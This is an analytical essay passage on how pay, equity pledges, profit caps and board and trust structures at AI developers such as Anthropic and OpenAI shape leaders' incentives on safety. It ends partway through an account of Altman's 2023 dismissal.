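Microsoft's contract is much more ordinary, and most boards could copy it. Nadella's salary was $2.5 million, and his target annual cash bonus was three times that. The board based 70% of the bonus on financial results and 30% on its assessment of his work in three equally weighted categories, one of which was security. His target stock award was $50 million, which depended on revenue growth and on how Microsoft's return to shareholders compared with that of other large companies.

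| Part of Nadella's target pay, fiscal 2025 | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | $2.5 million | 4.2% |
| Cash bonus: revenue and operating income | $5.25 million | 8.75% |
| Cash bonus: security | $0.75 million | 1.25% |
| Cash bonus: products, customers and culture | $1.5 million | 2.5% |
| Stock: revenue growth and shareholder return | $50 million | 83.3% |
| Total | $60 million | 100% |

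Security therefore accounted for one dollar in eighty. Growth in revenue from Xbox content and services had a 15% weight in the year's main goals for his stock awards. If that weight held for all three years of a $50 million award, that goal would be worth $7.5 million to him at target, ten times as much as security.

The board scored Nadella at 140% for security, out of a possible 200%, so the security part of his cash bonus paid $1.05 million instead of $750,000. If the directors had given him zero for security, his whole cash bonus would have dropped from $9.56 million to about $8.5 million, which is still above the $7.5 million target the board had set for a satisfactory year.

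The directors' reasons for the 140% mostly describe effort. Microsoft says that Nadella devoted the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to its Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide cybersecurity project. It also credits him with a new European security programme, help for more than 700 rural hospitals, and "quantifiable progress" in all six parts of the initiative, but gives no figures for that progress. Microsoft published a threshold, target and result for revenue, but not for security. The independent directors also considered Nadella's self-evaluation. For its other four top executives, Microsoft published only a combined score for all three categories, so shareholders cannot see how each of them did on security.

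In the board's defence, directors using their judgement can consider things that a count of breaches would miss. They also distinguished somewhat between Nadella's three scores, with security the lowest, against 160% for products and customers and 155% for culture. The 34,000 engineers are impressive, but they do not show that the bonus worked. A company worried enough about security to rewrite its bonuses would probably have moved engineers anyway, and $750,000 seems unlikely to have influenced someone with $60 million of target pay.

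Cybersecurity is also an easier case than the safety of advanced AI. Customers can leave after a breach, so Microsoft's financial goals already reflect some of the harm. Nadella's assessment addresses AI safety only indirectly. The directors mention, under culture and alongside recycling and clean water, his leadership on AI policy, including "the promotion of responsible AI innovation and diffusion".

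### What companies reward when they pay for AI

Other companies that consider AI in executives' incentives mostly reward adopting it or building skills and systems. Haggerty's *AI in Incentive Plans* reports that the pay consultancy Pearl Meyer reviewed about 2,500 proxy statements filed by listed companies in 2026 and found 58 companies that took AI into account in these incentives. Only 12% of the 58, or about seven, used an explicit AI measure. Another 60% included AI in wider goals for technology or efficiency, and 28% considered it when assessing individual executives. Only a few companies paid for financial results that they could trace to AI.

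One industrial company replaced an environmental, social and governance goal in its annual plan with a goal for using AI, weighted at about 5%. By contrast, one organisation's goals for an executive included writing guidelines for AI use and managing the risks. These examples come mostly from companies that use AI rather than build it, so they are weak evidence about what a frontier developer would do. They do show which aspects of AI are easiest for compensation committees to reward.

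Even the adoption of AI tools can be hard to measure. Haggerty warns that a bonus for deploying the tools may reward the rollout when staff barely use them, and he suggests that committees rely on judgement until they can measure results credibly. A bonus for completing safety tests could fail in the same way.

### How large a bonus would have to be

Pay for mission results faces a further problem in companies whose founders still run them, because a small rise in the share price can be worth far more to a founder than a bonus. At the offer price of $83, a 1% rise adds about $200 million to the value of Dario Amodei's holding. Even at the $58.90 that private investors paid in the spring (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*), a 1% rise was worth about $142 million. A security bonus as large as Nadella's would equal Amodei's gain from a rise of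 about a third of a cent in the share price.

Anthropic's board could have made all of Amodei's 2026 stock units and options, worth about $335 million at the offer price, depend on safety. But a 1.7% rise in the share price would have made up for losing them all, and the shares opened 34% above the offer price on their first day.

Amodei's promise to give away 80% of his shares reduces the problem but does not remove it. The promise is not legally binding. Even if he keeps it and cares only about the remaining 20%, a 1% rise in the shares' value is still worth $40 million to him, more than twice his 2025 package. He may care a good deal about what the other 80% can do for charity, in which case the pledge changes his incentives little.

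A smaller complication is Anthropic's policy that "each co-founder is paid equal compensation", quoted by Gerut (2026) in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*. The seven include Chris Olah, who leads research into how models work internally, and Tom Brown, who is in charge of computing power. A safety bonus for the chief executive alone would break with the policy, while a shared bonus would make each founder's pay depend partly on the work of the other six.

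Such bonuses would probably work better for hired managers, but they too can have very large holdings at these companies. According to Financial Express, Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, still had about 13.9 million options to buy shares at $1.30 each at the end of 2025. If he kept them until the listing, a 1% rise from the offer price would have added about $11.6 million to their value, more than nine times his annual salary of $1.25 million. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei made US$18 million in 2025* gives the reported 2025 pay of Sundar Pichai, who runs Google's owner, Alphabet, but did not found it, as $10.9 million. A different measure, which includes changes in the value of shares he has not yet received, puts it at $213.9 million.

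Defenders of safety bonuses can reply that the safety score matters more than the size of the bonus. If directors gave their own chief executive zero for safety in a public filing, employees and regulators would read it, and a founder with $20 billion might mind that more than losing the bonus. They may well be right, but the board could then publish the score without tying pay to it. The advantage of tying pay to the score is that it forces directors to reach a verdict every year, even when they would rather not.

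### A sample contract

The terms below are for a hired chief executive of an imaginary AI developer worth $1 trillion. She earns $2 million in salary, receives ordinary shares each year and already holds $50 million worth of them. On top of this, the safety award pays a fixed amount of cash, because an award in shares would be worth most after a year of rapid growth. The final column shows where each term could fail.

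| Term | What the company and its chief executive agree | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Size | The award is worth up to $20 million a year | Rivals or her own convictions may influence her more than money does |
| Gate | She receives nothing for a year in which the company releases a model without finishing the tests in its published safety policy | The company may weaken the policy |
| Incidents, 30% | Outside reviewers grade serious incidents, with the heaviest deductions for any that the company hid | A quiet year may reflect luck |
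| Outside tests, 30% | Independent testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour, using tests that the company has not seen | Models may behave differently when they detect a test |
| Judgement, 40% | The certifiers assess safety work that the incident count and outside tests miss | Staff may still put their effort into the parts with numbers attached |
| Threshold | The certifiers publish the required levels before the year starts, and no score can exceed 100% | They may set the levels too low |
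| Period | The company pays half after one year and half after five, less a deduction if later evidence lowers the score | Harm may appear later still |
| Certifiers | Three trustees without shares decide, and she can neither appoint nor remove them | They may lack information or the will to use their power |
| Delay | Her other bonuses leave out revenue lost because of a safety delay | She may describe an ordinary delay as a safety delay |
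| Changes | The certifiers must approve and publish any change, which takes effect the following year | They may agree to changes too readily |

Suppose in one year the certifiers give her 50% for incidents, 90% for outside tests and 80% for their overall judgement. Her score is 0.3 × 50% + 0.3 × 90% + 0.4 × 80%, or 74%. She receives $7.4 million after a year and may receive another $7.4 million after five. If the company had skipped a required test, she would get nothing, whatever her scores.

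The contract should also cover the leader's departure. NDTV Profit reports that in October 2026 Anthropic signed agreements that let some of its leaders' shares vest early if their jobs end in certain ways. Early vesting makes sense for shares that a leader earns by staying, but it would be a mistake for a safety award, since the leader might have been dismissed because of a safety failure.

Whether $20 million is enough depends on what she could gain by breaking the rules. Suppose that releasing a model before its tests are complete would raise the company's value by 20%, adding $10 million to her $50 million of shares. If she were otherwise on course for the full award and cared only about money, she would release the model early whenever she thought the certifiers had less than a 50% chance of finding out. Better detection would therefore improve safety as much as a larger award.

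For a founder with 1% of the same company, the early release would be worth $2 billion, a hundred times the award. She could also agree to forfeit some of her own shares if the company skipped its tests. Even if the certifiers were certain to find out, she would have to pledge at least a sixth of her shares to remove her financial gain from the early release. A board cannot impose that on shares she already owns, so she would have to volunteer.

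## The case for removing or reducing leaders' financial stake

A company could reduce what its leaders gain from growth instead of offering a safety bonus large enough to compete with those gains. The argument is that if nobody can measure success at the mission well enough to pay for it, the company should at least stop paying its leaders to act against the mission. Judges earn the same salary whether they convict or acquit for a similar reason. Nobody can measure justice well enough to pay for it, and a judge who kept a tenth of every fine would probably convict more people.

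Without her shares, the leader in the earlier example would gain nothing from approving a release with a 1% chance of disaster, so she would have no financial reason to overrule her safety staff. Removing the shares is also easier for the directors than setting a safety bonus, since they don't have to measure anything. But she would have no financial reason to be careful either, so she would have to care about the mission for some other reason.

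AI companies and their critics have tried or proposed four versions of this idea: granting no shares, capping returns, promising to give the money away, and paying cash instead of shares to staff who judge risk.

### A chief executive without shares

Sam Altman has run OpenAI on roughly the first of these terms. His salary was $76,001 in 2023, according to a tax filing cited in NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman makes $76,000 a year, doesn't own any equity*, and $66,000 in 2024, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026). He has explained that OpenAI needed a board with a disinterested majority to qualify as a nonprofit, and that he wanted to show he could separate his personal and professional interests. "I'm doing this because I love it," he told a Senate hearing in 2023. He does have a very small indirect interest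 through an old investment by Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run.

An interview in October 2026 illustrates the value of this freedom. Dina reports that when Altman was asked what would happen if OpenAI listed its shares and then missed its profit targets, he answered, "Then it falls. Maybe it falls a lot". He added that OpenAI was ready to grow its revenue more slowly than it could. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, the 7% stake that news reports once mentioned would be worth about $60 billion, and an executive who owned it would lose about $6 billion if the share price fell by a tenth. Altman would lose almost nothing, which makes it easier for him to mean what he said, though he also risks little by saying it.

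It is unclear whether Altman's lack of shares has made OpenAI more careful. With him in charge, OpenAI released ChatGPT and became one of the most valuable private companies in the world. If a chief executive's own shares were the main reason AI companies hurry, OpenAI should have been noticeably slower than its rivals, and it hasn't been. This test is imperfect because Brockman, many of the staff and the investors own shares, and they could put pressure on a chief executive who ignored them.

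Altman gradually came to regret holding no equity in OpenAI. *Sam Altman says he doesn't need equity in $27 billion OpenAI* (Robison, 2023) reported that he told a conference in June 2023 that he had wondered about taking a single share so that people would stop asking. By the end of 2024 he was saying that he would have taken "just some little bit" if he could go back. He also said that his choice had spooked investors, who read it as a sign that he did not expect OpenAI to succeed. By October 2026 he was calling it a mistake that had damaged trust. He regrets how the choice looked to other people, but none of these remarks suggests that he thinks shares would have improved his decisions.

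### The outside investments

People had reason to be suspicious, because Altman had other financial interests even without OpenAI shares. NBC Los Angeles estimated his net worth at $1.1 billion in late 2024, and The Daily Beast's *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation* put it at $3.3 billion in October 2026. Much of his wealth comes from stakes in companies such as Reddit, Stripe and Helion, and he has invested in hundreds of start-ups, some of which have made deals with OpenAI. He has also invested further using a line of credit secured by start-up shares, which makes him more exposed to a fall in their value.

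The clearest case is Helion, a nuclear fusion company that Altman has partly owned since 2014. Business Today, summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that he proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion, which was short of cash and behind on its technical promises. The deal would have valued Helion at about $35 billion, more than six times its previous valuation, so every 1% of the company would have gained at least $290 million on paper. Altman stayed out of the formal decision, and OpenAI declined to invest. But OpenAI signed an agreement that lets it buy up to 50 gigawatts of power from Helion by 2035, and Helion has since cited that contract to prospective investors.

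Altman also proposed that OpenAI buy or take control of Stoke Space, a rocket maker in which his husband had invested through their family office. People close to OpenAI say those talks are no longer active. OpenAI has backed Merge Labs, a company Altman helped to set up that is developing links between brains and computers. He sits on its board but owns none of it. In April 2025 he stepped down as chairman of Oklo, which is developing nuclear fission reactors, so that it could discuss supplying power to OpenAI without a conflict of interest.

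In May 2026 James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, asked Altman for OpenAI's policies on conflicts of interest, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Oversight chair seeks information from OpenAI’s Sam Altman about potential financial conflicts* (2026). He also asked for the records of an audit committee that OpenAI's board had created to investigate such conflicts. OpenAI never disclosed that committee's findings. That month, six Republican state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, to examine Altman's dealings before OpenAI sells shares to the public. They complained that his finances have "only limited alignment with OpenAI's financial performance", according to their letter, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO*.

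Limited alignment is the goal for anyone who wants to free a leader from commercial pressure. The attorneys general were thinking about future shareholders, and their complaint is fair from that perspective. Politics may also have played a part, since Musk was suing OpenAI at the time and Comer had supported Musk's work for the government. Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chair, testified that Altman had been "proactive and transparent" about his other companies.

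A stricter rule would also make a leader sell her outside holdings and keep her savings in assets such as government bonds. Index funds would be less suitable because they will probably buy OpenAI's shares soon after it lists. A blind trust, whose manager trades without telling the owner, would do little to reduce the conflict of interest from a stake like the one in Helion, because the owner knows about the stake and the manager cannot easily sell it.

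### OpenAI's profit cap

A company can also let people keep their stake but limit how much they make from it. When OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, it limited the first investors' returns to 100 times the money they put in, with everything above that going to the nonprofit. One of these investors who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. OpenAI also capped employees' returns and expected to set lower limits for later investors.

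A cap on gains makes shareholders less willing to take risks, because they give up the largest gains but still bear the losses. Options have the opposite effect because they shield their holders from losses. Suppose that the owners of the imaginary $1 trillion company may keep gains only until it is worth $1.05 trillion. A successful release would still add $200 billion to its value, but the owners would receive only $50 billion, and a disaster would still cost them everything. They would refuse the release if the chance of disaster were above about 5%, whereas owners without a cap would accept a chance of up to about 17%. Once the company's value reached the cap, the capped owners would refuse any gamble.

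But the cap has this effect only when investors are close to reaching it. An investor whose stake in OpenAI had already grown tenfold could see it grow tenfold again before reaching a cap of 100 times the original investment, so for years the cap gave hardly anyone a reason to slow down. It did more to determine who would receive the profits if AGI made OpenAI richer than any company in history.

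OpenAI dropped the cap in its 2025 restructuring, which turned the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. It said a cap had made sense when a single developer seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong competitors. It also had a financial reason, since SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, had reserved the right to cut a planned investment sharply if the restructuring did not go ahead. In exchange, the nonprofit received about a quarter of the company and a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. The nonprofit therefore gains more than before from ordinary success, but it has given up its claim to nearly all the proceeds of the extreme success that the cap was designed for.

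### The Anthropic founders' pledge

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that all seven of Anthropic's founders had pledged to give away "80% of our wealth". His stated worry was that AI would concentrate wealth to a degree that "will break society" (Fortune, 2026), and he was not trying to correct the founders' incentives.

The version of the pledge in Anthropic's filing is narrower and looser. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that it covers 80% of the founders' personal equity, and describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not decided when they will give, how much at a time or to whom. The Associated Press valued the pledge at $112 billion at the offer price. That fits the share counts in Financial Express, which total about 1.7 billion for the seven founders.

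If the founders keep their promise, its effect on their incentives depends on how much they care about the money they give away. When a founder's shares gain a dollar in value, he keeps 20 cents and the other 80 cents go to charity. If he values a donated dollar *k* times as much as a kept one, the gain is worth 0.2 + 0.8*k* dollars to him. The last column of the table applies this formula to Dario Amodei's holding at the offer price.

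| Value of a donated dollar (*k*) | Incentive left after the pledge | What a 1% rise is worth to Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | $40 million |
| 0.25 | 40% | $80 million |
| 0.5 | 60% | $120 million |
| 1 | 100% | $200 million |

A founder who places no value on donations would lose four fifths of his incentive to raise the share price, but such a person is unlikely to make the pledge or keep it. A founder who values a donated dollar half as much as a kept one still has 60% of the incentive, and one who values them equally has all of it. The pledge makes no difference to a founder who values a donated dollar more than a kept one, because he would have given the money away without it.

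The right to revoke weakens the effect further. If a founder with *k* = 0.5 has a one-in-four chance of changing his mind and keeping everything, the expected value to him of a dollar's gain rises from 60 to 70 cents.

Pledging shares to charity can even strengthen the incentive. When longer-serving employees pledge shares, Anthropic matches them three to one. Suppose that an employee pledges half of her shares and has a *k* of 0.5. When her original holding gains a dollar, she keeps 50 cents and charity gets $2, which she values at another dollar. The gain is worth $1.50 to her, so she has 50% more reason to want a higher share price than a colleague who pledged nothing. According to Canelakes, Anthropic's board may also add 2% of the company to its charitable fund each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline. People who joined Anthropic to do good thus have a respectable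 reason to hope that it grows quickly. A founder who plans to fund safety research with his shares might persuade himself that an early release is good for safety.

To weaken the incentive reliably, a founder would have to give the shares irrevocably to a charity that sold them and bought other assets. Only the 20% the founder kept would then rise and fall in value with Anthropic's. Founders can't do this until the restrictions on their shares end.

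### Cash for the people who judge risk

Companies can choose how to pay the staff who advise their founders, even though few could make the founders themselves give up shares. In 2024 Adam Scholl, who writes about AI risk, proposed that AI companies pay cash to their risk evaluators, the people who judge whether a new model is safe to build or release. He pointed out that AI companies pay nearly all their staff largely in equity, which would probably lose value if the company stopped releasing models. An evaluator with $3 million in shares would lose $600,000 if her warning lowered the share price by 20%.

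Replacing evaluators' shares with cash would be cheap. A company that replaced $600,000 of shares a year for each of 50 evaluators would need $30 million a year, less than 0.2% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 alone. It would also keep the shares it no longer gave them.

One objection is that a warning is more credible when the person giving it stands to lose money. If an evaluator with millions in shares says that the company must stop, her colleagues can see that she means it. Paying evaluators differently may also make engineers see them as outsiders and ignore them. Both points are plausible, though a company that gives more credence to risk estimates from people it likes has a more serious problem than pay. But such warnings help only if people give them, and a company probably learns more from ten evaluators who report what they find than from one who speaks up at great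 financial loss while the others keep quiet.

Deciding who counts as an evaluator is harder. One person designs a test, another runs it, a manager summarises the results and the chief executive decides whether to release the model. If shares distort the judgement of the first three, they presumably distort the chief executive's too, and her decision matters most. If only the junior staff were paid in cash, she would get a less biased report but still have the same reasons to disregard it. Long-serving evaluators would also keep the shares they had already earned.

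Bringing in outsiders avoids some of these difficulties. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that outside researchers, including teams from the AI testing organisations METR and Apollo Research, would evaluate its models' safety, according to TheWrap. Outside evaluators don't need shares in the company, but they do need access to its models and may worry about losing it if they are too critical.

### Money and motive in Musk v. OpenAI

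In a lawsuit heard by a jury in 2026, Musk accused his OpenAI co-founders Altman and Brockman of stealing a charity and using it to get rich. He had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years as a nonprofit. *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (Legum, 2026) reports that he described his gifts on the witness stand as "essentially free funding" for what became an $800 billion company.

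Brockman testified that his stake was worth almost $30 billion. That does not prove the accusation that he wanted the money from the start, since people who help build very valuable companies usually become rich. But OpenAI began as a nonprofit without conventional shareholders, and within eleven years its president had one of the largest fortunes in the industry. A founding promise that leaders will have no financial stake is therefore weak protection unless something prevents a later board from changing the structure.

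Musk could not point to a similar shareholding in Altman's case, so his complaint accused Altman of self-dealing through companies such as Helion. OpenAI made the same kind of argument about Musk, who had founded a competing developer, xAI. iTnews' *OpenAI defeats Elon Musk's lawsuit* reports that OpenAI's lawyer called the case a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Neither man held OpenAI shares, and Musk had asked for any damages to go to OpenAI's nonprofit arm, but each side still questioned the other's motives.

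No court has decided whether OpenAI's leaders abandoned the mission for money. On 18 May the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026). Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims. He had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*, and he filed the case in 2024. Musk said he would appeal. The judge warned that he might struggle, because when the time ran out was a question of fact and the jury had plenty of evidence.

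Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, told reporters that the verdict could encourage other start-ups to begin as nonprofits and make their officers rich later. He was speaking for the losing side, and the jury did not endorse that practice. Still, donors who read the judgment will learn that they have to sue at the first sign of change, when it may be hard to tell whether anything has gone wrong.

### Power and fame

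Removing the financial stake leaves the other attractions of the job. In 2023 Altman said he already had "enough money" but still got "a lot of selfish benefit" from running OpenAI, such as having an impact and being in the room for interesting conversations. Robison quotes Paul Graham, the founder of Y Combinator and Altman's mentor, on why Altman would work on something that did not make him richer. Graham's two explanations were that people often do so once they have enough money and that Altman "likes power."

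A leader who wants to be the first to build AGI has as much reason to hurry without shares as with them, and perhaps more, because an investor can own part of several rival companies, while the pleasure of being first is hard to share. Low pay might also change who applies. If a job offers enormous influence and hardly any money, the people who want it most will include some who care deeply about the mission and others who care deeply about influence, and a hiring committee may struggle to tell them apart.

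Anthropic's founders have separated power from money. Through a jointly owned company, they hold a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters and, according to Anthropic's filing, has no economic rights. The founders could give away all their ordinary shares and still outvote the other stockholders on those matters, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors. Amodei has said that he is "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power is accumulating in the industry, according to Fortune, but his pledge to give away 80% of his shares does not reduce his own part of that power.

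Despite this objection, removing a leader's stake may still help in a close decision, because a leader who wants both power and money has two reasons to rush and this takes away one of them. But supporters should expect less from it when the leader is already rich, since another billion may matter far less to him than influence.

### Who would take the job

Altman could work for $66,000 a year because he was wealthy before he took the job. A talented manager with no fortune could not easily do the same in San Francisco. Britain paid its members of parliament no salary until 1911, and people without a private income found it hard to serve. An AI company that offered its leaders neither shares nor a good salary would have a similar problem, and many of the rich candidates who remained would have outside investments like Altman's.

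A large cash salary would solve part of this. The company could pay a hired chief executive $18 million a year, about what Dario Amodei received in 2025, without tying any of it to growth. She would then have no reason to care about the share price beyond keeping the company solvent. But rival companies would offer shares. Krishna Rao's original 14 million options from Anthropic would be worth more than $1.1 billion at the offer price, equal to over 60 years of that salary.

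Some people would turn the job down if it didn't pay in shares, and a company with a mission might be glad to lose those who care most about money. But people who want to be rich can also be careful, and some of the candidates it lost would make the same kinds of decisions about releases at a competitor that pays in shares. A rule covering every developer would prevent this, though investors who regard a chief executive without shares as a warning sign would probably oppose it.

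## The case for relying on boards and trustees who can remove leaders

A chief executive with a fixed salary and no shares may still rush a release because she wants to be first. A board that dismisses her takes away her influence as well as her income, and it doesn't need a formula for judging her performance. School governors can usually tell that a head teacher is failing without agreeing on a definition of a good education. Directors could likewise conclude that a chief executive has become careless with dangerous models, even though nobody can measure the long-term benefit to humanity.

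Economists have a more general version of this argument. Oliver Hart, who helped to predict that companies would shed their social commitments, shared a Nobel prize in 2016 for work on incomplete contracts, which cannot cover everything that might happen. When a contract doesn't cover an event, the outcome depends on who has the right to decide. A charter written in 2015 or 2021 was bound to leave out most of what matters about AI in 2026. On this view, its drafters should have worried more about who would choose the people interpreting it than about its wording.

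Dismissal is a blunt tool because a board cannot scale it to the seriousness of what a leader does. Suppose that losing the chief executive would cost the imaginary $1 trillion company $100 billion as staff and customers left. Directors who weighed everything in money would dismiss her to stop a release with a 1% chance of doing $50 trillion of harm, since the expected harm is $500 billion. But they would keep her if the possible harm were $5 trillion, because the expected harm would be only $50 billion. She can do the same calculation, so she knows how much risk she can take without being dismissed. If the board had a good successor ready and the cost of losing her fell to $20 billion, she would have to take the threat of dismissal seriously in both cases.

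### What directors owe, and who can sue

Delaware's statute sets no weights for the interests that directors of a public benefit corporation must balance. A board therefore has legal cover whether it cancels a profitable model for safety's sake or releases it after a serious discussion. All of Anthropic's directors have the same duty to balance these interests, including those the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects. The trustees can choose directors who care about humanity, but those directors cannot ignore the stockholders.

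Anthropic's stock-market listing has made it much easier to sue over that balance. While the company was private, stockholders needed 2% of its shares to bring a case, a stake that would be worth close to $30 billion at the offer price. They now need only $2 million worth, or about 24,000 shares, which a charity or a concerned billionaire could buy quickly.

Winning would be much harder, because the law defers to informed directors without a conflict of interest. Companies can also usually shield directors from paying damages, because under the statute a director without a conflict does not act disloyally or in bad faith merely by getting the balance wrong, unless the charter provides otherwise. Hedge funds could use the right to sue too, and they generally have more money for lawyers than people concerned about pathogens. A fund with $2 million of shares could complain that Anthropic had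 sacrificed too much profit.

The duty is useful mainly because it lets directors who care about the mission act on it. It does little to constrain those who don't, so much depends on who appoints the directors.

### How Anthropic divides control

Before Anthropic prepared to list, its board had seven seats, according to the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026), who examined the certificate of incorporation in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. Common stockholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, investors with preferred shares elected one director, and the trust elected the other four, a majority. But Jay Kreps resigned from one of the trust's seats in May, and the trustees had still not filled it by early October, which left three directors from the trust and three others. Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so for several months the trust's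 directors could not outvote the other three on ordinary business.

The listing brought in a new arrangement with five classes of share.

| Class | Who holds it | What its holders vote on | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General matters, with 49.9% of the votes between them | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's own charitable fund | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |
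| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of a majority of directors | No |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes, including the election of the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, warns against adding the trust's power to the founders' 50.1% as if they were parts of one vote. The trust fills most of the board, and the founders fill the remaining seats. The founders also decide nearly everything else that comes before stockholders, such as shareholder proposals. Together, the trust and the founders can elect every director without any votes from the public.

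The founders' share always carries slightly more votes than all the Class A shares combined, because its voting weight grows whenever Anthropic issues more Class A shares. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, calculates that each founder could give away 98% of their shares and keep the same say. Inside the founders' company, each of the seven, including Dario Amodei, has one vote, so any four can direct the whole 50.1% of the vote, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Libnanews' *Anthropic* adds that some decisions need a larger majority.

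If the founders cannot reach a majority, Anthropic generally splits their votes in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the public would decide. The Legal 500 calls this a clever tie-breaker, but seven founders will rarely deadlock on a yes-or-no question unless one abstains or leaves.

The founders' control has no expiry date. It starts to end only when fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, so at least five of the seven must have gone. According to Libnanews, a 450-day transition then begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share for nothing. The whole process would take about a year and a half. The trust would keep its majority of the board, and Class A holders would elect the other directors. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board would also divide into three groups serving three-year terms. This is an old defence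 against hostile takeovers, because a bidder has to win more than one annual election to replace most of the directors.

This arrangement was a late addition. According to The Legal 500, Anthropic's first confidential draft of its filing had no founders' share and left control with the trust. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* cites two people familiar with the plan who said the aim was to insulate the founders from outside shareholders. That is a sensible aim just before selling shares to the public, but it does not explain why the trust could not have held the extra votes.

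### When the founders and employees can overrule the trust

If Anthropic's trustees decided that Dario Amodei should be replaced, they would have to act through the board. NDTV Profit notes that they cannot dismiss him themselves, and Anthropic gives them no authority over strategy or daily management. They would first try to persuade the directors they elected. If those directors refused, the trustees could remove them and elect others, and the new majority could vote to replace him. The founders could not block this with their 50.1%, because it does not count in elections for the trust's seats.

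The founders would need the employees' support to overrule the trust. The blogger thezvi, who read the whole filing, concludes that the two groups together can do so. The employees' part of this power comes from their Class E shares. They receive these almost entirely in proportion to the ordinary shares they have pledged to charity, so an engineer who has pledged nothing has hardly any say, however many ordinary shares she owns.

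The override therefore applies only to the limited matters on which Class E holders vote, and the founders must agree among themselves and then win over employees who have together pledged enough shares. It is also temporary, because the Class E shares expire with the founders' share. Once too few founders are left, the trust loses its most likely opponents, and thezvi expects it to run the company from then on.

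Anthropic has always had some override of this kind. When it announced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would rise over time. Critics worried that Amazon and Google might supply many of those votes. Both now hold Class N shares, which carry almost no votes, so a purely commercial revolt is less likely. Loops found no override in the certificate of incorporation that applied in early October. Holders could convert the trust's share into ordinary stock only if the trust and supermajorities of several share classes agreed. Loops inferred that any other route had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

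Giving the employees' votes to people who have pledged shares is a clever way to find voters who care about more than money. But their pledges also give them a charitable reason to want a high share price. Longer-serving employees probably hold a large part of these votes, and they are also the most likely to know and trust the founders. If the trustees dismissed a popular chief executive for moving too fast, they would have to hope that these employees took their side.

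### How the OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI

OpenAI has no separate founders' vote. The weakness of its structure is the overlap between its two boards. The Foundation's directors can remove the company's directors, but when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, almost all of the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. A Foundation director who wanted to remove the company's board for neglecting the mission would mostly be voting to remove herself and her colleagues.

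The main exception is Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. The committee belongs to the Foundation rather than the company, and it can require OpenAI to reduce a model's risks or stop its release, even if the model satisfies the company's own risk thresholds. In most cases this power is more useful than the power to dismiss leaders, because the committee can stop one release without having to decide whether the whole leadership should be dismissed.

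Much of this structure comes from bargaining with two state attorneys general, Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California. Charities have no shareholders to protect their assets, so attorneys general do it on the public's behalf, and OpenAI needed both of them not to oppose the restructuring. Jennings set out her terms in a Statement of No Objection, and Bonta reached a parallel agreement with the company. The main undertakings were:

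- The Foundation keeps the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and the power to remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must leave stockholders' financial interests out of account.
- The chair of the safety committee stays off the company's board but may attend its meetings and see the information its directors get.
- Within a year, at least two Foundation directors, including that chair, must not sit on the company's board.
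- OpenAI gives the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

The second undertaking goes further than the ordinary law of public benefit corporations. Anthropic's directors must weigh safety against profit, while OpenAI's are supposed to disregard profit on questions of safety. How much this matters depends on who decides which questions are about safety. Almost any decision about when to release a model involves both safety and money, and directors who want to treat it as commercial could probably find a reason to.

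Two directors out of a whole board also provide very little separation. They can ask awkward questions and contact an attorney general, but they cannot outvote the rest.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

Altman's brief dismissal in November 2023 is the main test so far of a board's power to remove the leader of an AI company. OpenAI's nonprofit board then had six members, including Altman and Brockman. The other four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who studied AI policy at Georgetown University. These four could act without stockholders' permission.

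On Friday 17 November the four directors dismissed Altman on a video call and removed Brockman as chair. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them and that they had lost confidence in him, but gave no examples. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. Brockman resigned that evening.

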